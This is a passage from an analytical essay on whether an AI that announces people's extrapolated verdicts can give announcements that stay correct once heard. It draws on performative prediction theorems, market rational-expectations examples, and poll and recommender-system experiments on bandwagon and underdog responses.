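Solving P = 0.9 − 0.8P gives 0.5. If the AI announces 50%, residents expect an even chance of a merger, and 50% of them approve.

The lottery has a drawback even when there was no problem to fix. A proposal that 54% of residents support whatever they expect would now have only a 90% chance of going ahead. Designers could avoid this by narrowing the band to between 49% and 51%, but then a tiny error would matter a great deal, because announcing 51% instead of 50% would raise the proposal's chance of going ahead from 50% to 100%.

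The calculation also assumes that people respond to how large the chance is. Under the knife-edge theory of survey questions, a small chance affects them as much as a certainty, so approval is 46% whenever q is above zero. The correct announcement is then 46%, and the AI has a one in ten chance of carrying out a merger that most residents reject.

It is doubtful that a verdict carried out by lottery is still what people wanted. Half the residents approved of a merger, but nobody asked them whether to settle it by drawing lots, and nearly all of them might object to that. The announcement is also correct only until the draw. After that, a majority wants the result that lost, because approval falls to 46% if residents learn the merger is coming and rises to 54% if they learn it isn't.

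Lotteries make more sense when people have equal claims than when only one person is involved. If two families have equally good claims to the last room in a care home, drawing lots is fair to both, and both might agree to it beforehand. A coin toss does Fred no harm if he doesn't mind whether he keeps the farm. But if he would want to keep it after the coin came up "sell", and to sell it after the coin came up "keep", he does mind, and the toss guarantees a result he will object to.

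The designers should therefore extrapolate the residents' verdict on the lottery itself, given that the residents know most of them will regret either result. If they would accept the lottery, the AI has some authority to draw lots.

If an action can be divided, doing part of it is usually better than randomizing. The AI could merge only some of the year groups, with the share rising from 0 to 1 over the same band. If residents respond to that share as they did to the chance of a merger, 50% is again the correct announcement. The AI then merges half the year groups, and approval stays at 50% because there is no random draw to change it.

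### Announcing a probability

A lottery changes what the AI does. The AI could instead change only the form of its announcement, from "Fred would keep the farm" to "there is a 70% chance that Fred would keep the farm".

The Fred who wants to prove the AI wrong could spend his year of reflection in many ways, depending on what he reads, whom he talks to and how the harvest turns out. In each possible year, he sells the farm in defiance if the AI's announced probability that he will keep it exceeds a certain limit, and otherwise he keeps it. If these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an announced probability P exceeds his limit in a share P of the possible years. The probability that he keeps the farm is therefore R(P) = 1 − P, which equals P at 50%, so announcing 50% is correct. He still reaches a definite verdict in each possible year, but the probability across those years can lie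 between 0 and 1.

No announced probability is correct if his limit is the same every year. Suppose he sells the farm whenever the AI announces a probability above 50% that he will keep it, and otherwise keeps it. The actual probability that he keeps it then drops from 100% to 0% as soon as the announcement exceeds 50%, so it never equals the announced probability.

Even when a 50% forecast is correct, it doesn't help the AI decide what to do with the farm. Fred also can't check whether it's correct, because it's compatible with either decision.

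### Forecasts that reveal what others know

Jordan's 1980 result concerns markets in which people trade under uncertainty. Such markets can lack a correct public prediction even if nobody faces a yes-or-no choice or applies a cut-off.

The difficulty is that a prediction can reveal what somebody else knows. Radner (1979), in *Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, described this effect in markets, where traders who understand how prices depend on information can infer from a price what better-informed traders know. Border and Jordan (1980), in *Expectations equilibrium with expectations conditioned on past data*, credit Green and Kreps with the first examples in which such inferences leave no consistent price. A small firewood market shows how this can happen.

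Two dealers, Anna and Ben, share a stock of 100 tons before the winter. Anna supplies family houses, which burn more wood in a hard winter. Ben supplies holiday cottages, which stand empty in one. Anna has a reliable weather forecast, but Ben has only the price to go on. At a price of p dollars a ton, they order these amounts:

| | Hard winter | Mild winter |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 85 − p/2 | 65 − p/2 |
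| Ben, if he knows the weather | 65 − p/2 | 85 − p/2 |
| Ben, if he doesn't | 75 − p/2 | 75 − p/2 |

While Ben doesn't know the weather, the price is $60 before a hard winter and $40 before a mild one, so he can work out the weather from the price. Once he does, his orders offset Anna's and the price is $50 before either kind of winter. He can't work out the weather from a price of $50, so he goes back to ordering 75 − p/2, and the prices return to $60 and $40.

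If a forecaster publishes $60 for a hard winter and $40 for a mild one, Ben can work out the weather from the forecast, and that makes the forecast wrong. Publishing $50 for both is also wrong, because Ben then can't work out the weather from it.

Both dealers' orders change smoothly with the price, but Ben's knowledge changes abruptly. He would learn as much about the winter from prices of $50.01 and $49.99 as from $60 and $40, but he learns nothing if both prices are exactly $50.

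The example works only because the dealers' orders cancel exactly. If an informed Ben ordered 66 − p/2 before a hard winter and 84 − p/2 before a mild one, the prices would be $51 and $49, and a forecaster could publish them and be right. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (1998), a review of this research, gives another counterexample but also summarises results showing that consistent prices exist in all but exceptional cases if the economy is smooth and meets some further conditions.

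Far fewer kinds of market data work in every well-behaved economy. Jordan (1982), in *Admissible market data structures*, proved that if traders learn anything from such data, they must see at least the price and their own trade. The price alone isn't enough, and neither is the price with the total volume of trade.

This explains what was missing from the firewood forecast. Suppose the forecaster tells Ben "$50 and 40 tons" before a hard winter and "$50 and 60 tons" before a mild one. The price is the same in both, but Ben can infer the weather from the forecast of his own order. Knowing the weather, he orders the forecast amount, so the forecast is correct.

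An announced verdict can reveal facts too. If the AI announces that the idealized Fred would move his mother to the care home, the actual Fred may conclude that the AI has seen a bad scan. But the idealized Fred already knew about the scan, so the announcement tells him nothing new about her health. Idealization therefore removes this cause of failure as long as the idealized self has the relevant facts. The problem can return if the designers idealize people by giving them more time but no more information, or if the idealized self doesn't know what other people want.

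Letting people keep what they have learned also helps. In Jordan's *A dynamic model of expectations equilibrium*, traders use market data from earlier rounds, and the process ends when they can learn nothing more from the market. Ben sees a price of $60, learns that the winter will be hard, and still knows it when the price drops to $50. An AI could give a town time to absorb one announcement before making another. This wouldn't help with a contrary Fred, because his verdict reverses even though he learns nothing.

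### Being right on average

Perdomo can do without continuity because the 2025 theorem asks for less from each prediction. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a person, p the prediction announced to that person, and y the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The forecaster chooses a list of tests. A test c(x, p) gives each case a weight, and the forecaster passes if the weighted average error is close to zero:

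|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε.

If the only test gives every case a weight of 1, predictions just have to match outcomes on average. A test that counts only farmers requires predictions to match outcomes on average among farmers. Other tests use weights that depend on the prediction, and can check whether about 70% of the people told "70%" do what was predicted.

The theorem starts with methods for a harder problem, a game in which an opponent sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. Perdomo proves that any method that keeps its errors under control in this game also works on people who react to predictions, however abruptly, since they can't be more awkward than the opponent. After n cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most

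Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n).

Here |C| is the number of tests, and Regret(n) is a limit on the total error the opponent can force in n rounds. For a finite list of tests that vary continuously with the prediction, Perdomo uses a method whose regret is at most √(n|C|). With ten tests and 95% confidence, the error is at most about 12 percentage points after 10,000 cases and 1.2 points after a million, and it may be much smaller.

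The guarantee means little if the tests are weak. Suppose many towns face the schools question with the 50% cut-off and react the same way. If the only test is average accuracy, the method announces 100% whenever its past predictions have not been too high overall, and 0% otherwise. The first town hears 100%, expects a merger, and 46% approve. The next hears 0%, expects no merger, and 54% approve. The method keeps alternating, and after every second town the average announcement and the average approval are both 50%. It therefore passes the test even though every announcement is wrong by 54 percentage points.

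More tests would rule out anything so crude, but some errors would remain. An AI could announce 50% to half the towns and 50.1% to the other half, choosing at random. Approval would be 54% in the towns told 50%, which would expect no merger, and 46% in the towns told 50.1%, which would expect one. The errors almost cancel, so a test that varies smoothly with the announced figure would barely detect them. Perdomo uses a similar jump in the outcome to show that a forecaster sometimes has to randomise to be right even on average.

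That might satisfy a pollster who publishes thousands of forecasts, but a resident of one of these towns hears only one announcement about her own school, and it is off by four points.

Predictions that pass the tests can also be uninformative. In Perdomo's example, the outcome is yes or no, and its probability is one percentage point above the prediction when the prediction is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the prediction is higher. A forecaster who is right on average stays close to 50%, and those predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster who always announced 0%, or always announced 100%, would be wrong just 1% of the time, but only because the announcements would steer people toward the predicted outcome.

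Perdomo's theorem also assumes that a prediction can change the outcome but not the facts that the forecaster predicts from. That may hold for a single announcement to Fred, but it becomes less plausible if the AI announces verdicts to him for years, because each announcement helps shape the person the AI will extrapolate from next time.

### When to stop looking for an answer

Designers can often find out whether a question has a correct announcement before the AI announces anything:

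- If there are only a few possible answers, predict the verdict that would follow each one. If no answer leads to itself, no announcement is correct.
- If the AI acts when a figure passes a cut-off, compare the verdict when people expect action with the verdict when they don't. If they want the action only while they don't expect it, look for a correct figure well away from the cut-off, and then consider changing the rule.
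- If the answer has no upper or lower limit, check whether the verdict always stays ahead of the announcement, as in the example of Fred's lifespan.
- If the announcement would tell the idealized self a fact it lacks, supply the fact and extrapolate again.

If these checks find no correct announcement, a rule from Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal applies: "Forcing a confident answer is a huge no-no in FAI [Friendly AI] theory". He was replying to people who asked how the AI would force individuals' wishes to agree. He said it wouldn't, because an AI that gets agreement by answering a different question defeats the purpose of asking.

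Using a lottery or a randomised announcement comes close to answering a different question. But Yudkowsky would accept some second attempts, such as a rule under which the AI varies how far it extrapolates, tries one alternative order of evaluation, and then gives up. The AI should search only a few possibilities and look for agreement rather than a particular result, and a human judge should check that the answer makes sense. By that standard, the designers could write a lottery into the schools rule before anyone knew the approval figures, but they couldn't try one band after another until the merger went through.

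Giving no answer also favors one outcome, because if the AI leaves Fred's farm alone, he still has it, just as if the verdict had been "keep". The AI should therefore tell him that his verdict depends on what his daughter does, so that he can talk to her before deciding for himself.

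## Finding the correct announcement and keeping it correct

When a correct announcement exists, the AI still has to find it. The obvious method is to announce a verdict, observe the verdict that results, announce that one instead, and repeat until the announced verdict matches the resulting one.

This works in the flood-defence example, where the response function was R(P) = 78 − P/2 and the correct announcement was 52. If the AI announces 60, residents want 48. If it then announces 48, they want 54, and repeating the step gives 51 and then 52.5. Each error is half the size of the one before, so the announcements soon settle at 52.

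The method fails in the schools example, where R(P) = 0.52 − 1.5(P − 0.5) and the correct announcement is 0.508. Starting from its private prediction of 0.52, the AI announces 0.49, 0.535, 0.4675 and 0.569, each 1.5 times as far from 0.508 as the one before. The tenth correction brings the announcement to 1, and after that the AI alternates between 0 and 1.

### The slope rule

What differs between the two towns is the slope of R, meaning how much the resulting verdict changes when the announced one rises by one. Let P* be the correct announcement and suppose the AI misses it by a small error e. If the slope near P* is s, then

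R(P* + e) ≈ R(P*) + s·e = P* + s·e.

The next announcement is therefore wrong by s·e, the one after that by s²·e, and the nth by sⁿ·e. The errors shrink if s is between −1 and 1 and grow if it is outside that range. If s is negative, the announcements alternate between too high and too low. If R is curved, the rule holds only close to P*.

The flood-defence and schools announcements are both correct, but only the flood-defence announcement is stable. After a small error, repeated correction returns to the flood-defence announcement, where the slope is −0.5, but not to the schools announcement, where the slope is −1.5.

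With a strong bandwagon response, the AI's first announcement can determine the outcome. When R(P) = 0.52 + 1.5(P − 0.5), limited to values between 0 and 1, the correct announcements are 0%, 46% and 100%. The middle one is unstable, but the other two are stable because R is flat at both ends. An AI that starts at 52% then announces 55% and 59.5%, and ends at 100%, while an AI that starts at 45% ends at 0%.

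### Correcting part of the way

The AI can steady the search by moving its announcement only a fraction a of the way toward the result. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − a(1 − s). In the schools example the multiplier is 1 − 2.5a, which is zero when a is 40%. If the AI announces 0.52 and the result is 0.49, moving 40% of the way down takes it to the correct announcement, 0.508, in one step. Any other fraction below 80% also gets there eventually.

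Choosing exactly 40% requires knowing the slope. An AI that doesn't know it can announce the average of all the results so far. In the schools example it would announce 0.52, 0.49, 0.5125, 0.5088 and 0.5083. This is partial correction with a shrinking fraction, since the average moves half of the way to the second result, a third of the way to the third, and so on.

Researchers have found the same benefit in more complicated settings. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad show in *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting* that market prices are steadier when producers forecast from a longer run of past prices. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining predictive models on data from several earlier rounds settles in a wider class of problems than retraining on only the latest round.

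Partial correction can't help when the slope is above 1. If the AI announces 47% to the strong-bandwagon town, approval is 47.5%, so moving the announcement towards the result takes it further from the correct 46%. The AI would have to lower its announcement after seeing approval exceed it, which makes sense only if it already knows the slope.

### Searching inside the model

Testing figures on a real town would change the reactions the AI is trying to measure. If residents hear 52% on Monday and 49% on Tuesday, their reaction on Tuesday isn't R(0.49), the reaction of people who have heard only that figure. They have also learned that the AI revises its announcements. And if the AI carries out each verdict when it announces it, the town's children change schools every time the announced figure crosses 50%.

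The AI should instead predict privately how the town would react to each figure if it were the first one residents heard, and publish only the last. When the answer is a single number, the AI can then find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible figures instead of by repeated correction. In the schools example, announcing 50% would produce 52% and announcing 75% would produce 14.5%, so the correct figure is between 50% and 75%. Halving the range ten times finds it to within a tenth of a percentage point, whatever the slope.

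The published figure then differs from the resulting verdict by exactly the error in the AI's model of R at that figure. Suppose the model overstates approval by two points throughout. The AI finds 51.6% and publishes it, but actual approval is 49.6%, so it has announced a majority that doesn't exist.

The slope also matters if the AI tries to correct the error publicly. Fully correcting the announcement to 49.6% would raise approval to 52.6%, creating a larger error in the opposite direction.

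### Forecasts repeated every year

The existence proofs of 1954 do not show whether someone who starts from the wrong figure will reach the right one, and economists soon took up that question. In 1957 William Baumol studied how successive polls and voting intentions affect each other, and in 1961 Devletoglou considered correct forecasts together with stability in *Correct Public Prediction and the Stability of Equilibrium*.

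Rothschild's *Cobweb Cycles and Partially Correct Forecasting* (1964) considers farm prices. In a cobweb model, farmers expect last year's price to return, so a high price leads to a large harvest and a low price the following year. Poitras's *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* traces such models back to 1930 and describes how economists gradually came to assume that producers had better ways of forming expectations.

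As Palacio-Vera summarises Rothschild's result, if the market is stable and the forecaster publishes the equilibrium price, the actual price approaches it in smaller and smaller swings. If he publishes any other price, the market never reaches equilibrium, whether farmers believe him fully or only in part.

The potato market shows why. Suppose farmers expect each year's price to be midway between the previous year's price and the published forecast. If last year's price was $80 and the forecaster publishes the equilibrium price of $66.67 every spring, the next three autumn prices are $63.33, $67.50 and $66.46, approaching his forecast. If he publishes $60 every spring, prices settle at $68, which is neither his forecast nor the equilibrium.

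A forecaster who wants to be right this autumn should publish $64, as before, but one who is willing to be wrong for a few years should publish $66.67 and not change it.

In Palacio-Vera's own model, with its contrary hermits and conforming trackers, people also learn from their mistakes by moving their expectations a fraction α of the way towards the actual outcome after each round. The slope is −1 for a group of only hermits, +1 for a group of only trackers, and somewhere in between for a mixed group.

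Suppose drivers choosing between two roads all want to avoid crowds. If they expect a share Z to take the first road, the share that takes it is 1.2 − Z, so the correct forecast is 60%. The forecaster announces 60%, but drivers only partly believe it and expect 70%, so 50% take the road. If they then expect 50% the next time, 70% take it, and the share keeps swinging between 50% and 70%. If they instead correct only 80% of their error, they expect 54%, and 66% take it. The next share is 56.4%, and the swings die out. Here the public does the partial correction, and the forecast of 60% eventually comes true however few people believed it at first.

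Trackers don't help the forecaster in this way. If he announces that seven-eighths of them will act but they expect only half that share, seven-sixteenths will act. Their expectation was correct, so they have no reason to revise it, and the announcement stays wrong. A forecast about trackers therefore comes true only if they believe it completely.

An AI announcing verdicts to a town of hermits could therefore be accurate despite some distrust, if the town has several rounds to adjust. In a town of trackers, its accuracy would depend entirely on its authority. But Palacio-Vera's model assumes linear responses without thresholds, so it doesn't cover an AI that acts when approval passes 50%.

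### Retraining a model on its own effects

An AI that predicts verdicts for millions of people won't correct one figure at a time. It will use a model that turns facts about each person into a prediction, and its developers will retrain that model on how people responded to earlier predictions. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) worked out when such retraining settles down. Their condition uses three quantities:

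- Sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly people react. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, the data that result from using them differ by at most ε·d. The distance between two sets of data is how far, on average, the points in one have to move to turn it into the other.
- Smoothness, β, concerns the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The loss has a gradient, which measures how quickly the penalty changes as the parameters change. A one-unit change in either the data or the parameters may change the gradient by at most β.
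- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature. A one-unit change in the parameters must change the gradient by at least γ, so the loss has a single, definite lowest point.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single model that further retraining leaves unchanged.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof. Let G(θ) be the best model for the data that result from using model θ, and compare two models, θ and φ, that are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most ε·d. That difference changes the gradient by at most β·ε·d. The lowest point of the loss is where the gradient is zero, and because the gradient changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ. So

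‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)·‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one model that retraining doesn't change, and that each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

For a single announced number and a squared-error loss, (P − y)², both β and γ are 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, where ε is the largest absolute slope of R. The theorem thus extends the slope rule to models with many parameters. Because it requires the absolute slope in the one-number case to be below 1 everywhere, it also rules out a second correct announcement.

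*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the factor approaches 1. Cutting an error to a tenth of its size takes four rounds at a factor of 0.5, 22 at 0.9, and 230 at 0.99.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also points out that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three conditions fails. Retraining can fail even when people hardly react. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the loss is a straight line, so its lowest point is always at one end of the permitted range. The slightest reaction reverses the line's slope, and the model jumps from one end of the range to the other in every round. Designers therefore have to choose the loss carefully, as well as estimate how people respond.

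### What "performatively stable" means

In this research, a performatively stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. It is a fixed point, like a correct announcement, but it may not recover from small errors. The figure of 0.508 for the schools is performatively stable, even though repeated correction moves away from it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that result from using the model never count against it. Retraining can also settle because some kinds of data have disappeared. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites research showing that language models trained repeatedly on generated text can lose part of the original text's variety. Similarly, an AI that learned only from residents who still answered its questions might settle on a verdict after the dissenters had stopped replying.

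Outside the theorem's conditions, a fixed point may exist but be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the search remains manageable if retraining can push models only slightly apart, but soon becomes PPAD-hard if it can push them further. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The difficulty lies in the calculation, so it also affects an AI that searches privately.

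Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both obstacles by using many models instead of one. They keep the successive models that a standard learning method produces and choose one at random for each use. On average, no single model would have done appreciably better on the resulting data. This holds however people react, even if their response changes abruptly.

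Announcements that converge may still be of little use to one person. The contrary Fred, for example, sells the farm only if the announced chance of his keeping it exceeds 50%. If the AI corrects each announcement fully to match his last verdict, the announcements alternate between 0% and 100%. If it instead announces the average of his past verdicts, the sequence is 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50% and 57%. These announcements approach 50%, but Fred still reverses his verdict every time.

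### Asking again until the answer stays the same

These results make somewhat more precise Yudkowsky's remark that the order of evaluation can iterate into a steady state. In his example, each definition of wisdom corresponds to an announcement, and the definition that the wiser self chooses next corresponds to the response. The process settles if each change to the definition is smaller than the previous change by some fixed factor.

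Nobody has shown that definitions of wisdom behave this way. If they did so from every starting point, everyone would reach the same endpoint, but Yudkowsky allows that different starting points may lead to different endpoints. His picture is closer to the strong-bandwagon town, where the corrections settle on a figure that depends on the first one.

He adds that each round increases what he calls distance, which the mathematics leaves out. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the verdict to the person as he is now. Greater distance weakens the case for acting on a verdict faster than it weakens the case for holding back. If convergence is so slow that it takes 22 rounds to cut the remaining disagreement to a tenth, then by the time the answer is nearly steady, the actual Fred may no longer be able to make sense of it.

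### When the response itself changes

Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at different times produces the same data. This assumption is doubtful for people who live with an AI's verdicts for years.

Suppose parents in the schools example visit a merged school elsewhere and dislike it, so that private approval falls from 52% to 47%. With the underdog response, the correct announcement falls only from 50.8% to 48.8%, because the lower announced figure leads some residents to approve. With the mild bandwagon response, whose slope is 0.5, it falls from 54% to 44%. When the response has slope s, the correct announcement moves by the change in private approval divided by 1 − s. An AI therefore has to keep its announcements up to date more carefully when people follow them than when people resist them.

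The slope can drift too. Correcting 40% of the way was ideal at a slope of −1.5 and still works if the slope flattens to −0.5. If residents become so contrary that the slope falls below −4, the same correction makes every error larger.

Averaging all past results worked well when R stayed fixed, but it works badly when R drifts because old results never drop out. If the correct announcement in the schools example rises by one point a year, an AI that always corrects 40% of the way stays one point behind. An AI that averages everything is about four points behind after 14 years. Palacio-Vera makes the general point that a group has to reach equilibrium before the equilibrium moves.

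Residents may also learn how the AI makes its announcements. Once they know it adjusts for their underdog response, they can work out from the announced 50.8% that its private prediction was 52%. If they react to the 52%, approval falls to 49% and the announcement is wrong. The AI could allow for this, but it would then need a model of what residents believe about its model of them.

Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to responses that depend on the whole history of earlier models, but they compare the mixture with other models on the data that actually arose. An AI could pass that comparison even if a different first announcement would have led the town to quite different views.

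Yudkowsky feared this kind of drift. He wanted people to work out their own philosophies, because otherwise they might consult their extrapolated volition and be told that "the only answering procedure you know is asking your volition". If people answered questions only that way, the AI would have no errors left to learn from.

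## Estimating how people react to an announced verdict

Repeated correction settles on a correct announcement only if the slope of R at that announcement is between −1 and 1. The slopes used so far, such as −0.5 for the flood defences and −1.5 for the schools, come from made-up examples. The closest real evidence comes from experiments on how voters react to polls and how viewers react to predictions of what they will like.

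### Polls chosen at random

People who support a policy they think is popular may have been swayed by the majority, or they may assume that others agree with them. To tell these apart, David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be, from 0 to 100, to vote in a referendum for troop reductions in Afghanistan, for more free trade agreements and for public financing of elections. After some unrelated questions, they gave each participant a random number between 20 and 80 for each policy, presented as the percentage of Americans who supported it, and asked again. They told participants at the end that the percentages were random.

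Raising the announced support from 20% to 80% raised participants' own support by 8.11 points on average. The slope of R is therefore about

8.11/60 ≈ 0.135.

The 95% range is roughly 0.06 to 0.21, well inside the stable range. If the town with the schools responded this way, R(P) would be 0.52 + 0.135(P − 0.5), and the correct announcement would be 52.3%. Publishing the private prediction of 52% would be off by less than a third of a percentage point.

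The slope varied widely by policy and by people's starting position. It was 0.225 for free trade, but only 0.10 for Afghanistan and 0.06 for public financing, and the last two could be due to chance. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that free trade stood out because it didn't divide people by party and because many participants had no firm view of it. Across all three policies, the slope was about 0.31 for people who started at exactly 50 and close to zero for those who started at 0 or 100.

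The estimate of 0.135 assumes that the response is a straight line and that people's reactions, measured moments after they read a poll, will last. It also treats someone who answers 50 as equally likely to vote either way. If people instead vote yes whenever their answer is above 50, the slope could be much steeper in places. On free trade, 20% of participants began at 49, 50 or 51, or nearly 7% per point of the scale. If each extra point of announced support moves these people up by 0.31 points, about 2% of all voters cross 50, so support rises by about two points for every extra point announced. Support can't keep rising this fast, because there are soon no undecided people left to move, but a correct announcement near an even split could be unstable.

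Rothschild and Malhotra's participants only said how they would vote. Farjam (2021), in *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, had people vote on how to divide a real $1,200 among politically active organisations. When participants saw polls, votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average, while votes for the least popular options and those in between fell. The effect was similar across voting systems and political issues. Farjam's result doesn't give a slope, because it compares seeing a poll with not seeing one, but it shows that people can still follow the majority when their votes have consequences.

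### Voting after the first results

Before 1918, British general elections lasted a fortnight or more, and newspapers printed each day's results before other constituencies had voted. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* examines eight of these elections. A constituency that voted on the eighth day instead of the first swung an extra 1.65 percentage points towards the party that won nationally. Swing is the average of one party's gain and the other's loss, so an extra 1.65 points is enough to overturn a majority of up to 3.3 points. Almost a tenth of the seats had majorities smaller than that.

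The order of voting was not random. County seats tended to vote after the towns, and constituencies voted two and a half days later, on average, for every 100 miles they were from London. To account for this, the study compares each constituency with itself in other elections, when it voted earlier or later. But a typical constituency's voting day varied by only about two days, so the comparison has little variation in timing to use.

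Other explanations are harder to rule out. Just after voting began in 1886, the veteran Liberal John Bright accused Gladstone of hiding his conversion to Irish Home Rule, which may have lost the Liberals votes in places that had not yet voted. Late voters may also have backed the leading party to give it a clear majority.

The bandwagon peaked about halfway through the elections and then weakened, partly because the last places to vote were more remote and responded less to the national result. But the study finds that voters' enthusiasm for the winner also faded, and its model gives a possible explanation. Voters who know little about the parties take an early lead as a sign that better-informed people prefer the leader. But if the next day's swing is very large, they realize that many other voters were just as uninformed and were copying the first day's result. Residents who saw approval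 of the school merger rise sharply after an announcement might likewise conclude that their neighbors were only following the AI.

Nobody recorded what those British voters expected, but a survey of the 1980 American primaries did ask. Early that year, 63% of the Democrats and independents who expected Jimmy Carter to win the nomination also wanted him to win, compared with 7% of the rest. *Expectations and Preferences in Presidential Nominating Campaigns* (Bartels, 1985) showed that much of this gap came from wishful thinking. It estimated both effects together and found that preferences affected expectations almost twice as strongly as expectations affected preferences.

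Even so, each extra point of confidence that Carter would win raised an undecided voter's chance of preferring him by about 0.375 points, with a wide 95% range of about 0.06 to 0.69. The estimate also depends on debatable assumptions, such as that following the news affected people's preferences only by changing whom they expected to win. Expectations had almost no effect when nearly everyone expected the same winner.

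Bartels's figure concerns the chance of winning, which can change much faster than the level of support. Suppose the AI will merge the schools only if it announces more than 50% approval, and announcing 51% instead of 50% makes residents ten points more confident that the merger will happen. If Bartels's figure applied here, an undecided resident's chance of approving would rise by 3.75 points. Assuming nobody else reacts, the town's slope would be 0.75 if a fifth of residents are undecided and 1.25 if a third are. An announcement near a cut-off could therefore be unstable even in a town that barely reacts to ordinary polls.

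### When people follow and when they resist

Real elections have produced both responses. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) describes two cases that come close to experiments. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical faults made some people vote after the first results were out, and those voters moved towards the leader. In India, a ban on publishing polls took effect at different times in different states, and trailing parties did better where people could still see polls.

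Lammers and colleagues also followed 1,007 Polish voters through the 2019 parliamentary election, asking them a month beforehand how they planned to vote and afterwards how they had voted. They found that 14% of those who had planned to vote for one of the two leading parties switched to a smaller one, while 22% of the smaller parties' supporters switched to a leading one. The leading parties had started with more supporters, so the two movements almost cancelled out. Their combined share fell only from 64.1% to 62.8%, although 17% of voters had moved between the two groups. Such cancelling may be why the older review that Rochberg cites found no large net effect of polls.

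People who knew less about politics were more likely to switch to a leading party. The odds of switching were 39% lower for each standard deviation increase in score on a political quiz. People who cared more about equality were more likely to leave a leading party for a trailing one, with odds 55% higher for each standard deviation. A need to belong, the usual explanation for joining a bandwagon, predicted neither kind of switch. However, Lammers and colleagues counted every switch, including any that had nothing to do with polls.

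They then asked about 400 Americans and Europeans to imagine electing a board member, and told them that either 90% or 10% of the other voters supported their preferred candidate. Some participants had to imagine that they had forgotten a little about the election, and others that they had come to think it fair to include both candidates in important decisions. Those who imagined forgetting were more willing to desert a trailing candidate. Those who imagined caring about fairness were more willing to desert a leading one, though in Europe this difference could have been due to chance. The experiment only weakly supports the Polish result, because telling people to imagine a motive for switching comes close to telling them to switch.

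If the Polish pattern holds, idealization should weaken the bandwagon response. Idealized residents have read the reports on both schools, so they have less need to treat a majority as evidence. They may still sympathize with the losing side, perhaps more so after a year of reflection. Their slope could therefore be lower than an ordinary town's, and possibly negative.

People's reactions also depend on how the announcement is presented. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections* (Fleitas, 1971), participants knew little about the candidates, yet poll results alone did not make them switch toward either the leader or the underdog. They switched only when they also received information meant to stir their emotions. An AI that tells people what they would want if they were wiser adds something like that emotional appeal to the bare figure.

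People may also react to whether support is rising or falling. In *How election polls shape voting behaviour*, Dahlgaard et al. told participants that a party had gained or lost support, and the participants' voting intentions moved in the same direction, more strongly after a gain. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports the same pattern and no underdog response. But in the British elections, late voters followed the party winning overall rather than the one gaining seats. If a town does respond to trends, its reaction to 52% will depend on whether the AI's previous figure was 49% or 55%, so R must also depend on the previous announcement.

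### Predictions of a person's own taste

An announced verdict is about Fred himself, unlike a poll, which tells him what other people think. Recommender systems are a closer comparison because they predict how much a particular person will like a film or a joke.

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate some films. According to lecture slides from the University of Michigan, about 60% of these ratings stayed the same, and more did so when users saw an accurate prediction. When the researchers altered the prediction to make it wrong, users shifted their ratings towards it. Users could also tell when a system was manipulating its predictions.

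Those users were partly remembering old opinions. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, studied opinions people were forming for the first time. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers told most of them, regardless of their tastes, that a recommender system predicted they would rate it 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. In the second, a real system predicted how 197 people would rate shows they had never seen. Some people saw the true prediction, and others saw a figure 1.5 stars lower or higher. In the third, 61 people rated jokes after seeing predictions that were accurate or wrong by up to 1.5 stars.

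Each slope is the difference between the average responses, divided by the three-star difference between the announced ratings. For the real predictions, the responses below are the number of stars by which people's ratings differed from the system's unaltered prediction.

| What people saw | Response to the lower figure | Response to the higher figure | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, prediction shown before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.23 |
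| Sitcom, prediction shown after watching | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, system described as an early test version | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.08 |
| Various shows, real prediction altered by 1.5 stars | −0.12 | +0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, real prediction altered by 1.5 stars | −0.53 | +0.53 | 0.35 |

Trust in the system clearly affected the slope. When the researchers said that the system was still under development, the slope fell to 0.08, which is small enough to have arisen by chance. An AI with a long record of being right might therefore produce a steeper slope than any in the table.

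Viewers reacted about as strongly when they saw the prediction after the episode, when it could no longer affect how they experienced the show. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction probably influences people while they are deciding on an answer. This is a problem for estimating the slope of R, which concerns what Fred wants, because the AI's announcement might change only what he says he wants.

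In the joke experiment, the response was close to a straight line. If q is the rating a person would give without seeing a prediction, the result suggests roughly

R(P) = q + 0.35(P − q).

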